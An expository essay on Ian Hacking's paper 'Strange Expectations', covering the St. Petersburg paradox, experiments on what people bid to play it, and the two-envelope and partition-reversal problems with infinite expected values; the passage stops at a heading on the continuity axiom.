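# Ian Hacking's "Strange Expectations" and games with infinite expected value

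## The St. Petersburg game and Hacking's $25 remark

Ian Hacking (1936–2023) was a Canadian philosopher and historian of science. Fjelland, in *About Ian Hacking*, counts the concept of probability among his main subjects. Hacking's six-page paper *Strange Expectations* appeared in the journal *Philosophy of Science* in December 1980. Later writers mostly cite it for one sentence giving Hacking's view that few people would pay even $25 to play the St. Petersburg game, a coin-tossing game with an infinite expected value. The paper is mainly about another problem involving expected value, in which two ways of dividing up the same possibilities lead to opposite conclusions about which of two gambles to take.

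The expected value (or expectation) of a gamble is the sum of each possible payoff multiplied by its probability. Suppose a die pays $12 on a six and nothing otherwise. Its expected value is $12 × 1/6 + $0 × 5/6 = $2. The 2014 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* uses this example to show what expected value means in practice. After one throw the average win is $0 or $12, but over many throws it approaches $2. Someone who pays $1 a throw can therefore count on gaining about $1 a throw in the long run, at the expense of whoever runs the game. At $2 neither side has the advantage, so $2 is the fair price. The classical theory of gambling equates a gamble's fair price with its expected value. A person who cares only about money, and to whom an extra dollar matters equally whether she is rich or poor, should then accept any price below the expected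 value.

In the St. Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss *n*, the player wins 2^n dollars.

| First heads on toss | Probability | Prize | Probability × prize | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | $2 | $1 | $1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | $4 | $1 | $2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | $8 | $1 | $3 |
| 4 | 1/16 | $16 | $1 | $4 |
| 5 | 1/32 | $32 | $1 | $5 |
| … | … | … | … | … |
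| 25 | 1/33,554,432 | $33,554,432 | $1 | $25 |

Each line adds $1 to the expected value, because the prize doubles whenever the probability halves. There is no last line, so the expected value is infinite and exceeds every finite price. It depends heavily on the rare prizes. To justify a price of even $25 by expected value alone, a buyer has to count every prize up to $33,554,432.

The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* emphasizes that every possible prize is finite. Three times in four, the player wins $4 or less. The paradox is a conflict between the rule and the judgement that it would be absurd to pay one's whole fortune for a single game. The game does not produce a formal contradiction.

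### From a letter of 1713 to Menger

The problem originated in a letter that the Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote on 9 September 1713 to Pierre Rémond de Montmort, who had published a book on games of chance. Bernoulli asked what a player should expect to win by throwing a die until the first six, if the prize is 1 coin for a six on the first throw, 2 on the second, 4 on the third, and so on. The first six comes on throw *n* with probability 5^(n−1)/6^n. Each further throw multiplies the probability by 5/6 and the prize by 2, so each term in the sum for the expected value is 5/3 times the one before, and the sum grows without limit. Montmort replied in November that such problems were not difficult, but did not work it out. In February 1714 Bernoulli told him that the answer was infinite.

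In a letter to Nicolaus of 21 May 1728, Gabriel Cramér, a mathematician from Geneva, replaced the die with a coin. He also proposed that sensible people value money by the use they can make of it. This is the idea of utility, a number for how much an outcome is worth to a person. Cramér first tried a utility that stops rising above a certain sum, and then one equal to the square root of the sum won. In his version the prizes start at one coin, so the square-root rule gives an expected utility of ½·√1 + ¼·√2 + ⅛·√4 + …, or about 1.7. The game is therefore worth about 2.9 coins, the guaranteed payment with the same utility.

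Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli published a similar solution in 1738, in the journal of the St. Petersburg academy from which the game takes its name. He acknowledged Cramér's priority. In his account utility grows as the logarithm of wealth, so that doubling one's money always adds the same amount of utility, whatever one starts with. If we ignore what the player already owns, the calculation for the game in the table is short. The utility of 2^n dollars is *n* × log 2, and the expected utility is

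log 2 × (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + …).

The series in brackets adds up to 2. The expected utility is therefore 2 × log 2 = log 4, the utility of $4, so the game is worth $4. Daniel's own formula includes the player's wealth, and the value of the game rises slowly with it. For a game whose prizes start at one ducat, Mattalia (2025), in *The Saint Petersburg Paradox and Its Solution*, gives the value as 2 ducats for a player who owns nothing, about 4 for one who owns 100 ducats and about 6 for one who owns 1,000.

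Some critics found the logarithm implausible, since it makes the step from $2 to $4 worth as much as the step from $512 to $1,024. In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger raised a more damaging objection, that larger prizes bring the problem back. Suppose the game pays 10^(2^n) dollars, which comes to $100 for heads on the first toss, $10,000 on the second and $100 million on the third. If utility is the base-10 logarithm of the money, these prizes have utilities of 2, 4 and 8. Each line of the table then adds 1 unit of utility, and the sum is again infinite. The same problem arises for any utility function without an upper limit, because one can always choose prizes that grow fast enough to make the sum infinite. Menger concluded that utility must have an upper limit. Modern writers usually state the game with prizes worth 2^n units of utility, without specifying what the prizes are.

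### What the remark is evidence of

On page 563 of his paper, Hacking writes that "few of us would pay even $25 to enter such a game." The 2014 entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes this and adds that many commentators agree. Hacking is predicting what people would do. To show a fault in the theory of rational choice, one also needs the premise, which the entry states explicitly, that most of us are rational. If people turn the game down because they handle long odds badly, their refusal does not show that the theory is wrong.

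Even with the second premise, the remark counts against pricing gambles by expected money but not against Daniel Bernoulli's theory, which implies that $25 is far too much for a player of modest means. The remark also doesn't apply to Menger's version, where the smallest prize is $100 and $25 would be a bargain. To argue against a theory of unbounded utility, one needs a different judgement, that some finite price is too high no matter how the prizes grow. Many people share that judgement, but it is harder to test than Hacking's.

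The odds make the reluctance to pay $25 easy to understand. The prizes for the first four tosses are $2, $4, $8 and $16, so the player loses $23 half the time, $21 a quarter of the time, $17 one time in eight and $9 one time in sixteen. She comes out ahead only if the first four tosses all land tails, which has a probability of 1 in 16. (The 2014 entry mistakenly gives it as less than 1 in 25.) Half of these winning games end on the fifth toss, with a gain of $7.

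A player who pays $25 a game can still be behind after a million games. Mattalia simulated a million games with prizes starting at €1, and the average win was €11.14. With prizes twice as large, as in the table, the average would have been about €22, so a player paying €25 a game would have lost about €2.7 million. She would get ahead eventually, because a result that the mathematician William Feller proved in 1945 implies that the typical average keeps rising without limit. But it rises by only about $1 each time the number of games doubles. A St. Petersburg player who pays $25 may therefore need many millions of games to come out ahead, whereas a few hundred throws of the die are enough to show a player that $2 is the right price.

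### What people bid

In *The mean, the median, and the St. Petersburg paradox* (2009), Hayden and Platt, two neuroscientists at Duke University, tested the game with real money. A week before the game, they gave twenty students $5 or $10 so that the students would come to regard the money as their own. Each student named a bid, and the experimenters then drew a price at random. Students who bid above the price paid it and played, while the others kept their money. Because a bid determined whether a student played but not the price, students gained nothing by bidding more or less than the game was worth to them. The median bid was $1.75.

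Another 220 people, most of them *New York Times* readers who had signed up for online surveys, said what they would pay to play a hypothetical game. The median bid was $1.50, and the most common was $1. Fourteen people said they would pay nothing, and three quarters offered $2 or less, although the highest bid was $50,000. The small sums the students had in hand could have held down their real bids, but cannot explain the hypothetical bids, which were no higher.

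Prizes in these experiments started at $1, half as much as in the table above. When Hayden and Platt varied the smallest prize, bids changed in proportion to it, so it is reasonable to double the bids for comparison, which gives medians of $3.50 and $3. These support Hacking's claim that few people would pay $25, a figure far above both medians. Other guesses were also high. Daniel Bernoulli thought a reasonable man would gladly sell his chance for twenty ducats in a game starting at one ducat, which corresponds to $40 here. *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* puts the usual limit at $10 for a game starting at $1, or $20 on the doubled scale.

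Hayden and Platt's explanation is that people judge the game by its median payoff, the amount that the player is as likely to exceed as to fall short of. Half of all games starting at $1 pay $1, and the other half pay $2 or more, so any figure between the two will do, and by convention statisticians take $1.50. Several further results favour this over the older explanations:

- They limited the game to 3, 5, 8, 10 or 15 tosses, which gave expected values from $2.50 to $8.50. Bids stayed at $1.50 or $2. Doubt about whether the house could pay enormous prizes is therefore a poor explanation, since people bid no more when the top prize was $8.
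- They offered packages of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 games. Bids per game rose with the size of the package, and so does the median of the average payoff. If diminishing utility of money were the cause, bids per game should have fallen.
- Of 254 written comments, 105 referred to the chance of some particular outcome. Only eight referred to anything like diminishing utility, and eight to distrust of the offer.

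They also cite an experiment by Eike Kroll and Bodo Vogt in which waiting time doubled instead of money. People tend to take risks with waiting time, yet they still put a low value on the game.

This is a persuasive description of how people arrive at their bids, though Hayden and Platt allow that other models might fit the same data. The median would be a poor rule for rational choice, because it assigns a value of zero to a gamble with a 49% chance of a million dollars and nothing otherwise. Hayden and Platt do not recommend it for gambles in general, but they argue that the paradox dissolves because averages from the game never settle and its expected value is undefined rather than infinite. That conclusion seems hasty, since every term in the sum for the expected value is positive, and mathematicians ordinarily assign the value infinity to such a sum when it grows past every bound. If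 the expected value is infinite, one would expect the averages to keep climbing.

In the largest and most recent experiment, Mattalia put three hypothetical questions to almost 1,500 economics and business students in Turin. For a game that paid €1, €2, €3, €4 and so on, with an expected value of €2, the students offered €2.09 on average. For a doubling game that stopped after seven tosses, with an expected value of €3.50, they offered €3.08. For the full St. Petersburg game, starting at €1, they offered €5.08, or about €10 on the scale of the table. Unlike the American respondents, these students offered more when the limit on tosses was removed. The method may explain part of the difference. Mattalia reports averages, which a few high bids can pull up. The single bid of $50,000 would have lifted the American average above $200. The students also met the unlimited game directly after the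 limited one, which drew attention to the change.

Experiments also support an older explanation of the bids, Nicolaus Bernoulli's suspicion that people treat very small probabilities as zero. He put the cut-off for this game at 1/32. If prizes start at one coin, only the first five outcomes then count, and each adds half a coin, so the game is worth 2.5 coins. *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox* (Neugebauer, 2010) reports experiments in which several hundred students bid no more for longer games than for one of five tosses, which fits Bernoulli's conjecture.

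A traditional defence of expected value is that a game nobody could honestly offer has no bearing on real choices. In *On the Empirical Relevance of St. Petersburg Lotteries*, Cox, Sadiraj and Vogt (2008) addressed this defence with nine shortened games that anyone could pay out, limited to between one and nine tosses and played for real money. Thirty subjects could enter each game for €0.25 less than its expected value, and one of their nine decisions was chosen at random to count. At least 80% accepted the games of up to three tosses, but refusals became more common as the games grew longer. The nine-toss game cost €8.75, had an expected value of €9 and could pay at most €512. People who decline it are turning down a favourable gamble in which nothing is infinite. Reluctance to pay $25 for the St. Petersburg game may therefore have the same source, an ordinary dislike of risking a likely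 loss for an unlikely gain. If so, Hacking's remark is weak evidence that the infinite sum is the problem.

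## Hacking's new problem: two divisions of the same possibilities give opposite advice

The abstract of *Strange Expectations*, reproduced on the online archive PhilArchive, announces a new problem about expected value and does not mention the St. Petersburg game. The problem involves two options, H and T. A partition divides the possibilities into cells, exactly one of which contains the truth. H has the higher expected value in every cell of one partition, but T has the higher expected value in every cell of another partition of the same possibilities.

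Hacking's problem is worse than the St. Petersburg game, where expected value gives a single answer, a price that seems too high. A defender of expected value can accept that price and blame the conflict on poor intuitions about enormous prizes. Nobody can accept both answers to Hacking's problem. Someone who argues "whichever cell I am in, H is better, so I should take H" can use the other partition to argue in the same way for T.

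Reasoning cell by cell is usually safe. Suppose the throw of a die determines what H and T pay, and H's expected value is $1 higher than T's if the number is odd and $3 higher if it is even. Overall, H's expected value is higher by ½ × $1 + ½ × $3 = $2. If we divide the throws into low and high numbers instead, the two differences must still average $2, so T cannot have the higher expected value in both cells.

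The reasoning resembles dominance, the principle that one should prefer an option that is better however things turn out. But dominance compares actual payoffs, and in Hacking's problem H can pay less than T in some outcomes within a cell and still have the higher expected value there. The reasoning is closer to the sure-thing principle of the statistician Leonard Savage. Under this principle, if a person would prefer H whether she learned that some event had happened or that it had not, she should prefer H before learning either. In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) extend the principle to infinitely many cells and find that people whose preferences generate the St. Petersburg paradox violate the extended version.

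The abstract does not describe H and T. The following examples come from other writers and have the form Hacking announced, but his own game may have been quite different.

### Two St. Petersburg games

Chalmers (2002), in *The St. Petersburg Two-Envelope Paradox*, gives an example with almost no arithmetic. Option H pays the winnings X from one St. Petersburg game, and option T pays the winnings Y from a second, independent game.

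Suppose we divide the possibilities by the value of X. If X is $1,024, then H is worth $1,024, while T still has an infinite expected value, because the result of one game has no effect on the other. Every possible prize is finite, so T has the higher expected value whatever X is. If we divide the possibilities by the value of Y instead, H has the higher expected value in every case for the same reason. Yet the two games are exactly alike, so nobody has a reason to prefer one to the other.

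Chalmers points out that any actual win from a game with infinite expected value is less than that value, so a player who has seen her winnings would always rather play again. It does not follow that she would gain by exchanging unseen winnings for those of another game.

A sceptic could reply that each cell requires comparing a finite number with an infinite one, and that such comparisons mean little. The next example has only finite numbers in its cells.

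### Two envelopes

In a well-known puzzle, one envelope holds twice as much money as another, and a player receives one of them at random. If hers holds *x* dollars, the other seems equally likely to hold 2*x* or *x*/2, an average of 1.25*x*. By this reasoning she should switch, and after switching she should switch back. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tacitly Infinite Decision Problems* explains, the chances cannot be equal for every *x*. The other envelope cannot hold half a cent if hers holds one cent, or double her amount if hers holds more than half of all the money in the world.

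Correcting this mistake does not always remove the puzzle. Broome (1995), in *The two-envelope paradox*, showed that under some legitimate probability distributions, switching still looks better whatever the player's envelope holds. One such distribution uses a coin that lands tails with probability 2/3, which is tossed until it lands heads. If it lands tails *n* times first, one envelope gets 2^n dollars and the other gets 2^(n+1). The probability of this pair is (1/3)(2/3)^n. A fair coin then decides which envelope the player gets.

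Suppose her envelope holds $4. The pair is then either $2 and $4, which had a probability of 2/9, or $4 and $8, which had a probability of 4/27. In both cases she had an even chance of getting the envelope with $4, so the odds between the pairs remain 2/9 to 4/27, or 3 to 2. The other envelope holds $2 with probability 3/5 and $8 with probability 2/5, and its expected value is

3/5 × $2 + 2/5 × $8 = $4.40.

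The same odds apply to every amount above $1, so the other envelope is always worth 10% more on average.

| Player's envelope | Other envelope | Expected value of the other | Expected gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $2 for certain | $2.00 | $1.00 |
| $2 | $1 or $4 | $2.20 | $0.20 |
| $4 | $2 or $8 | $4.40 | $0.40 |
| $8 | $4 or $16 | $8.80 | $0.80 |
| $1,024 | $512 or $2,048 | $1,126.40 | $102.40 |

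If we sort the possibilities by the amount in the player's envelope, switching is better in every cell. But the set-up treats the envelopes alike, so the table also holds with the two envelopes swapped. If the other envelope holds $4, for example, the player's own is worth $4.40 on average. So keeping is better in every cell when we sort by the amount in the other envelope. This is Hacking's problem, with keeping as H and switching as T.

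The possibilities can also be divided by the pair of amounts. In every cell of this partition, the player is equally likely to hold the smaller or the larger amount, so neither keeping nor switching has the advantage.

To see how the same game can produce all three results, multiply each possible gain or loss from switching by its probability.

| Pair | Player holds the smaller amount | Player holds the larger amount |
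|---|---|---|
| $1 and $2 | +$0.167 | −$0.167 |
| $2 and $4 | +$0.222 | −$0.222 |
| $4 and $8 | +$0.296 | −$0.296 |
| $8 and $16 | +$0.395 | −$0.395 |
| … | … | … |

Each row adds up to zero, which is the tie. Sorting by the player's own amount combines each loss with the gain in the row below. For instance, a player holding $4 has either the larger amount from the $2 and $4 pair or the smaller amount from the $4 and $8 pair, and −0.222 + 0.296 is positive. Since the entries grow from row to row, all these sums are positive, as is the $0.167 at the top, for a player holding $1. Sorting by the amount in the other envelope combines each gain with the loss in the row below, and every sum is negative.

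The gains in the table add up to infinity, and so do the losses. Chalmers observes that one can always regroup such a series so that all its terms are positive or so that all are negative, and that the series has no definite sum. Norton (1998), in *When the sum of our expectations fails us*, concludes that the expected gains for the separate amounts give no reason to switch, because a decision has to rest on the sum of all of them and that sum is not meaningful.

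Once a player opens her envelope and finds $4, her expected gain from switching is a definite 40 cents. Even before opening it, she knows that she will want to switch whatever she finds. Ackermans (2025), in *Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox*, considers the principle that the value one places on an option now should equal the value one expects to place on it later. Under this principle, her knowledge would be a reason to switch before opening the envelope. He concludes that one must give up either this principle or probability distributions like Broome's.

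### When the reversal cannot happen

Let D be the amount that H pays minus the amount that T pays. Suppose that the expected size of D is finite, where size means that a loss of $5 counts as 5, just like a gain of $5. For any partition into cells C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on, the expected value of D is then

E(D) = P(C₁) × E(D | C₁) + P(C₂) × E(D | C₂) + P(C₃) × E(D | C₃) + …

Here P(C₁) is the probability that the truth lies in cell C₁, and E(D | C₁) is the expected value of D if it does. If H has the higher expected value in every cell, no term is negative and at least one is positive, so E(D) is positive. If T has the higher expected value in every cell of another partition, the same formula makes E(D) negative. E(D) is a single number, so it cannot be both positive and negative, and Hacking's problem cannot arise.

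The proof assumes countable additivity, the rule that the probability of an infinite list of separate cells is the sum of their probabilities. It also assumes that the expected size of D is finite, which makes the total the same however we group its terms.

Any limit on the prizes satisfies the second assumption. Suppose the largest permitted pair of envelopes is $512 and $1,024. A player who holds $1,024 certainly has the larger amount and loses $512 by switching. This happens in only about one game in 227, but the expected loss exactly cancels the expected gains from all the smaller amounts. Without a limit, there is no amount at which switching is certain to lose money.

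The problem requires that the possible gains and the possible losses from choosing H over T, weighted by probability, both add up to infinity. The two partitions can then always be constructed. The first groups each loss with enough gains to outweigh it, which is possible because the gains never run out, and the second does the same with gains and losses exchanged. If only the gains added up to infinity, they would outweigh the losses under every partition. Infinite expected values for H and T are not sufficient. If H is a St. Petersburg game with a $1 bonus and T is the same game without it, both have infinite expected values, but H is ahead by $1 in every cell of every partition.

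The step that fails is the inference from a higher expected value in every cell to a higher expected value overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this step "expectation conglomerability". Amos Nathan, who replied to Hacking in 1984, also treats repartitioning as a source of fallacies, according to his abstract on PhilArchive.

### Picking a whole number at random

The problem can arise even when no prize exceeds $1, if we drop countable additivity. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti thought we should be free to drop it. He required probabilities to add up over finitely many cells, but not over infinitely many.

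If someone picks a positive whole number at random, with every number equally likely, each number must have probability zero. If each had a probability of one in a billion, for example, the first two billion numbers would have a total probability of 2, which is above the maximum of 1. The zero probabilities of all the numbers add up to zero, even though one of the numbers is certain to come up. Countable additivity rules out such a choice, but de Finetti allowed it.

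Suppose someone picks two such numbers, X and Y, independently. Option H pays $1 if X is larger, and option T pays $1 if Y is larger. If X is one million, only a million possible values of Y are no larger than X, and their total probability is zero. Y is therefore larger with probability 1, so T is worth $1 and H is worth nothing. The same is true for every other value of X. If we divide the possibilities by the value of Y instead, H is worth $1 in every case and T is worth nothing.

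The reversal disappears if the numbers have an upper limit. If both come from the range 1 to 1,000, Y has a 99.5% chance of being larger when X is 5, but only a 10% chance when X is 900. Averaged over all values of X, the chance is just under one half. Any given number is smaller than almost all the others if the range is large enough, and in an infinite range this is true of every number. The problem in de Finetti's example therefore comes from choosing uniformly among infinitely many numbers, while the problem in the envelope game comes from the prizes.

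### Long runs, confidence intervals and fiducial probability

In his abstract, Hacking suggests that the problem may be connected with inference in the short and long run, confidence intervals and fiducial probability. He does not explain these connections there, but one can see how each might arise.

The usual argument for expected value relies on the average over many repetitions. Suppose a player plays Broome's envelope game many times. Over the games in which her own envelope held $4, her average gain from switching approaches 40 cents, but over the games in which the other envelope held $4, her average loss from switching approaches 40 cents. Over all the games, the average never settles, because from time to time a single huge gain or loss outweighs everything before it. She therefore can't use the long-run average to decide whether to switch in a single game until she has decided which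 series of games it belongs to, and different series support opposite choices.

Confidence intervals involve a similar choice. Suppose a scale is accurate to within 2 grams 95% of the time, whatever the true weight. The interval from 2 grams below the reading to 2 grams above it is then a 95% confidence interval, because for each possible weight, 95% of readings produce an interval that contains it. The statistician Jerzy Neyman based his theory on this guarantee in the 1930s. If we divide the possibilities by true weight, the guarantee holds in every cell.

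Someone betting on the weight after a reading of 10 grams has to sort by the reading instead. She needs the probability that the weight is between 8 and 12 grams given this reading, and that probability depends on what she knew beforehand. If she knew that objects of this kind almost always weigh more than 12 grams, she should put the probability well below 95%.

The statistician R. A. Fisher hoped to do without such prior knowledge. His fiducial probability turns the known behaviour of the scale directly into a probability for the weight. After a reading of 10 grams, and with no other information, the weight has a 95% fiducial probability of lying between 8 and 12 grams. Fisher inferred that a probability that holds for every weight also holds for every reading. Reversals of Hacking's kind show that this inference is not always safe, since a bet can be favourable for every value of the unknown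 quantity and unfavourable for every possible observation.

The statistician Mervyn Stone had published an example of this in 1976, known as the Flatland paradox. Hacking does not mention it in his abstract and may not have had it in mind. Druilhet (2015), in *On the Flatland paradox and limiting arguments*, describes a four-sided die with faces marked *a*, *b*, *a*⁻¹ and *b*⁻¹. Someone tosses it an unknown number of times and writes down the results, erasing any letter and its inverse when they are next to each other. The remaining string is hidden from the statistician, who sees only the string produced by one more toss under the same rule. She has to guess the hidden string, so she needs to know whether the last toss added a letter or cancelled one.

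One way to divide the possibilities is by the hidden string. If that string has any letters, one of the four faces cancels its last letter and the other three add a letter. If it is empty, every face adds a letter. Deleting the last letter of the visible string therefore gives the right answer at least 75% of the time, whatever the hidden string was.

We can instead sort the possibilities by the visible string. If it is not empty, four hidden strings could have led to it: the one without its last letter, and three longer ones whose last letter has just disappeared. Each would have produced the visible string with probability 1/4. If the statistician considered all hidden strings equally likely beforehand, each of the four now has probability 1/4, so the probability that the last toss added a letter is 1/4. If the visible string is empty, that probability is zero.

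H is a bet that pays $1 if the last toss added a letter, and T is a bet that pays $1 if it cancelled one. For every hidden string, H is worth at least 75 cents and T at most 25 cents. For every visible string, H is worth at most 25 cents and T at least 75 cents.

As in de Finetti's example, the conflict comes from giving equal weights to infinitely many possibilities. Statisticians call such a set of weights an improper prior because its total is infinite, so it is not a probability distribution. With a probability distribution, averaging over hidden strings and averaging over visible strings must give the same probability that the last toss added a letter. Druilhet checks this for a version in which all hidden strings up to a large length M are equally likely. The probability is still 1/4 for visible strings shorter than M, apart from the empty one, but these turn up only about a third of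 the time. The rest of the time, the visible string has length M or M + 1, and the last toss certainly added a letter. The average is 1/3 × 1/4 + 2/3 × 1 = 3/4, which matches the result of averaging over hidden strings.

In *Inconsistency between Frequentist and Bayesian inference, approximation of improper priors*, Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié (2026) prove a limit on how far one can defend the improper prior as an approximation to a distribution of this kind with a very large M. When a prior leads to a conflict like Stone's, its conclusions differ from those of any genuine distribution by at least a fixed amount, on average over the data that distribution predicts. For any given visible string, the approximation becomes perfect as M grows, but most of the strings that turn up are then near the new maximum length.

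Druilhet does not think improper priors as such cause the conflict. There are three times as many strings of each length as of the length before. Equal weights for all strings therefore make a hidden string one letter longer than the visible one nine times as likely as a string one letter shorter. This is a strong assumption about length, although it looks like ignorance. If the statistician instead gives every length equal weight, the prior is still improper, but the probability that the last toss added a letter is 3/4 for visible strings of two or more letters, and the conflict disappears.

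## The view that the games are at fault

Using expected value to judge ordinary gambles gives consistent results, so some writers blame the trouble on games with unlimited prizes. They argue that such a game is badly defined, that nobody could honestly offer it, or that no prize could be worth as much as the game requires.

### Nathan's reply to Hacking

Amos Nathan replied to Hacking in *False Expectations* (*Philosophy of Science*, 1984). According to his abstract on PhilArchive, he surveys fallacies that come from repartitioning a distribution, reordering the terms of an expected value, or misunderstanding expected gain. He gives conditions for games of chance to be well posed and says he resolves Hacking's cases. He also discusses the St. Petersburg paradox, but doesn't say he resolves it.

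A problem is well posed if its statement determines a single answer. The usual mathematical definition of expected value includes a condition of this kind, since a gamble has no expected value if its gains and its losses both add up to infinity. Switching in Broome's envelope game fails this condition, so the two partitions are only two ways of grouping a sum that has no total. The St. Petersburg game meets the condition because it has no losses, so the condition can dispose of Hacking's problem but not of the older paradox.

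But a player holding an envelope still has to keep it or switch. The rules give every prize and every probability, and only a number for her average gain is missing. If that missing number makes the game ill posed, expected value cannot guide her choice, as people who think the theory is incomplete also believe.

Nathan also criticises Feller's attempt to find a fair price for the St. Petersburg game. Feller's price per game depends on the number of games played, *n*, and equals log₂ *n* dollars. It is $10 for 1,024 games and about $20 for a million. For a single game the formula gives a price of zero, although the player always wins at least $2.

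Nathan did not want to ban unlimited games altogether. The 2014 entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his warning that their important applications "have nothing to do with gambling and lie in the physical world." He gives no example, but textbooks contain several. Suppose a lamp stands a metre from an endless straight wall and flashes in random directions. If distances along the wall are positive to the right and negative to the left, the position of a flash has no expected value, because the sums for the two sides are both infinite. Physicists use the same distribution to describe the spread of frequencies in a spectral line.

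### Jeffrey's objection that nobody can offer the game

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey raised a more practical objection in *The Logic of Decision*. Anyone who offers the St. Petersburg game, he wrote, "is a liar, for he is pretending to have an indefinitely large bank." Buffon and Fontaine had made similar objections in the eighteenth century. Even if a government printed the money, Jeffrey argued, a prize of a billion billion dollars would cause so much inflation that the game would still have a finite expected value in real terms. He thought the expected value would also be finite if the prizes were things money cannot buy, such as 2^n years of healthy life.

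Jeffrey had a good reason to keep infinite values out of his theory. If heaven has infinite value, a 1% chance of it is worth as much as a 99% chance. If each good deed raised someone's chance of heaven by one percentage point, the deeds after the first would then add nothing to the expected value.

One reply is that people can sincerely make bets they cannot cover. A person might not realise that her funds could run out, or might accept a small risk of owing more than she has. The 2014 entry points out that when a gambler fails to pay, we do not conclude that there was never a bet. The current entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the bank does not need unlimited funds in advance. The prize is always finite, so the bank can toss the coin first and raise the money afterwards. If inflation reduces the value of large prizes, larger ones can compensate.

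These replies make the game easier to imagine, but a real player would still doubt that she would be paid. Hájek, in *In Memory of Richard Jeffrey*, argues that this doubt does not solve the problem. In Jeffrey's theory, a rational choice depends on what the person believes, regardless of the facts about banks. If she believes the offer has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being genuine, its expected value is a trillionth of infinity, which is still infinite.

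However, her doubts could grow with the size of the prize. Suppose she is 90% confident of being paid if the first toss lands heads, and her confidence falls by a tenth with each further toss. The first line of the St. Petersburg table is then worth $0.90 to her instead of $1, the second $0.81 and the third about $0.73. All the lines together add up to only $9. But if she also thinks there is one chance in a trillion that the bank would honour every prize, each line is worth at least a trillionth of a dollar. There are infinitely many lines, so the sum is again infinite. Jeffrey's objection therefore succeeds only if her confidence approaches zero as the prizes grow.

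Hájek thinks Jeffrey had a restriction of this kind in mind, but finds it hard to reconcile with the rest of Jeffrey's philosophy. Jeffrey wanted decision theory to leave people free to hold any consistent set of beliefs, and it is consistent to think that a bank might keep its word. The restriction also conflicts with Jeffrey's teacher Rudolf Carnap's principle that only contradictions should have a probability of zero.

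Hájek and Smithson (2011) look for a compromise in *Rationality and Indeterminate Probabilities*. They discuss the Pasadena game, a relative of the St. Petersburg game with alternating gains and losses, whose expected value depends on the order of its terms. Any option that carries some probability of playing this game may also have an undefined expected value. They suggest that a person should give the prospect of playing an indeterminate probability, represented by a range from zero, which allows her to make decisions, to some positive number, which keeps her mind open.

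Hacking's problem also remains if the game has only a small probability of being genuine. If Broome's envelope game has one chance in a trillion of being genuine and otherwise pays nothing, every expected gain and loss from switching is a trillionth as large. The gains and the losses each still add up to infinity, and one can still construct the two partitions.

### Limits on utility

The economist Kenneth Arrow proposed in 1970 that a rational person's utility function has an upper bound. Under this proposal, even a genuine offer from a bank with unlimited funds has finite value, because beyond some point larger prizes are hardly better.

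In the simplest case, a player values each dollar equally up to 2^24 dollars ($16,777,216) and places no value on anything above that. The first 24 lines of the St. Petersburg table contribute $1 each, or $24 in total. The coin lands tails on all of the first 24 tosses with probability 1/2^24. Every prize after that counts as 2^24 dollars, so together these prizes contribute 1/2^24 × 2^24 = $1. The game is therefore worth $25, which is Hacking's figure.

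| Largest amount that counts | Value of the game |
|---|---|
| $32 | $6 |
| $1,024 | $11 |
| $1,048,576 | $21 |
| $16,777,216 | $25 |
| about $1.1 trillion (2^40) | $41 |

Each doubling of the cap adds only $1, so the game is worth a modest sum under any cap a person might find plausible. It doesn't follow that people have such a cap in mind. Hayden and Platt's median bids, doubled to match this version of the game, were $3 and $3.50. A cap would explain these bids only if people saw no value in money beyond $4 or $6.

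Utility can be bounded even if every extra dollar is worth something. Someone can therefore accept a bound while doubting, as many people do, that there is any sum beyond which an extra dollar is worth nothing. Suppose the utility of *w* dollars is *w*/(*w* + 1,000,000), which rises with every extra dollar but never reaches 1. Then $1 million has a utility of 0.5, $9 million has 0.9 and $99 million has 0.99.

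A cap also removes the reversal in the envelope game. Suppose the envelopes contain either $1 and $2, with probability 0.6, or $2 and $4, with probability 0.4. The player is equally likely to get either envelope.

| Player holds | Probability | Average gain from switching | Probability × gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.3 | +$1.00 | +$0.30 |
| $2 | 0.5 | +$0.20 | +$0.10 |
| $4 | 0.2 | −$2.00 | −$0.40 |
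| Total | 1.0 | | $0.00 |

If she holds $2, there is a 0.3 probability that it came from the first pair, in which case she loses $1 by switching, and a 0.2 probability that it came from the second, in which case she gains $2. The weighted sum is −$0.30 + $0.40 = +$0.10. The average gains for $1 and $2 are the same as in Broome's unlimited game, but her weighted loss with $4 cancels the weighted gains with $1 and $2. If we sort by the amount in the other envelope instead, the weighted gains from switching are −$0.30 for $1, −$0.10 for $2 and +$0.40 for $4. Neither partition favours the same option in every cell, and both give a total of zero.

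Bounded utility has the same effect even if the envelopes can hold any amount, because the difference in utility between two options then always has a finite expected size.

A game with unlimited prizes can still have a finite expected value if large prizes are rare enough. The 2014 entry describes an insurance policy that pays a person's estate $100 for every birthday she has reached. The policy has no maximum payment, but if people live to about 80 on average, it is worth about $8,000, ignoring interest.

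The same is true of envelopes. *The two envelopes probability paradox* (2012) works through a case in which the smaller amount can be any positive sum, but its probability falls exponentially as the sum grows. If the smaller amount averages $100, a player who finds $20 should switch, because the other envelope holds about $29 on average, but a player who finds $1,000 should keep it, because the other holds only about $520. Switching pays only below about $277, and a player who always switches gains nothing on average. *The Two-envelope Problem* (2015) cites Broome's proof that the paradox can't arise if the amounts have a finite average. A ban on unlimited prizes would therefore exclude many games that produce no paradox.

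The 2014 entry expresses doubt that utility has a natural limit, since someone who is tired of ice cream can still enjoy Mozart. In a 1977 comment, the mathematician and game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out that the prizes need not be money or goods. A lottery ticket might lead to an experience unlike any its owner has had, such as entering a monastery, climbing a mountain or doing research that could have spectacular results. Examples like these make the game easier to imagine, but don't settle whether the value of such experiences has a limit. Russell and Isaacs note that Sprenger and Heesen, who consider bounded utility psychologically more realistic, cite the same comment.

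### The continuity axiom

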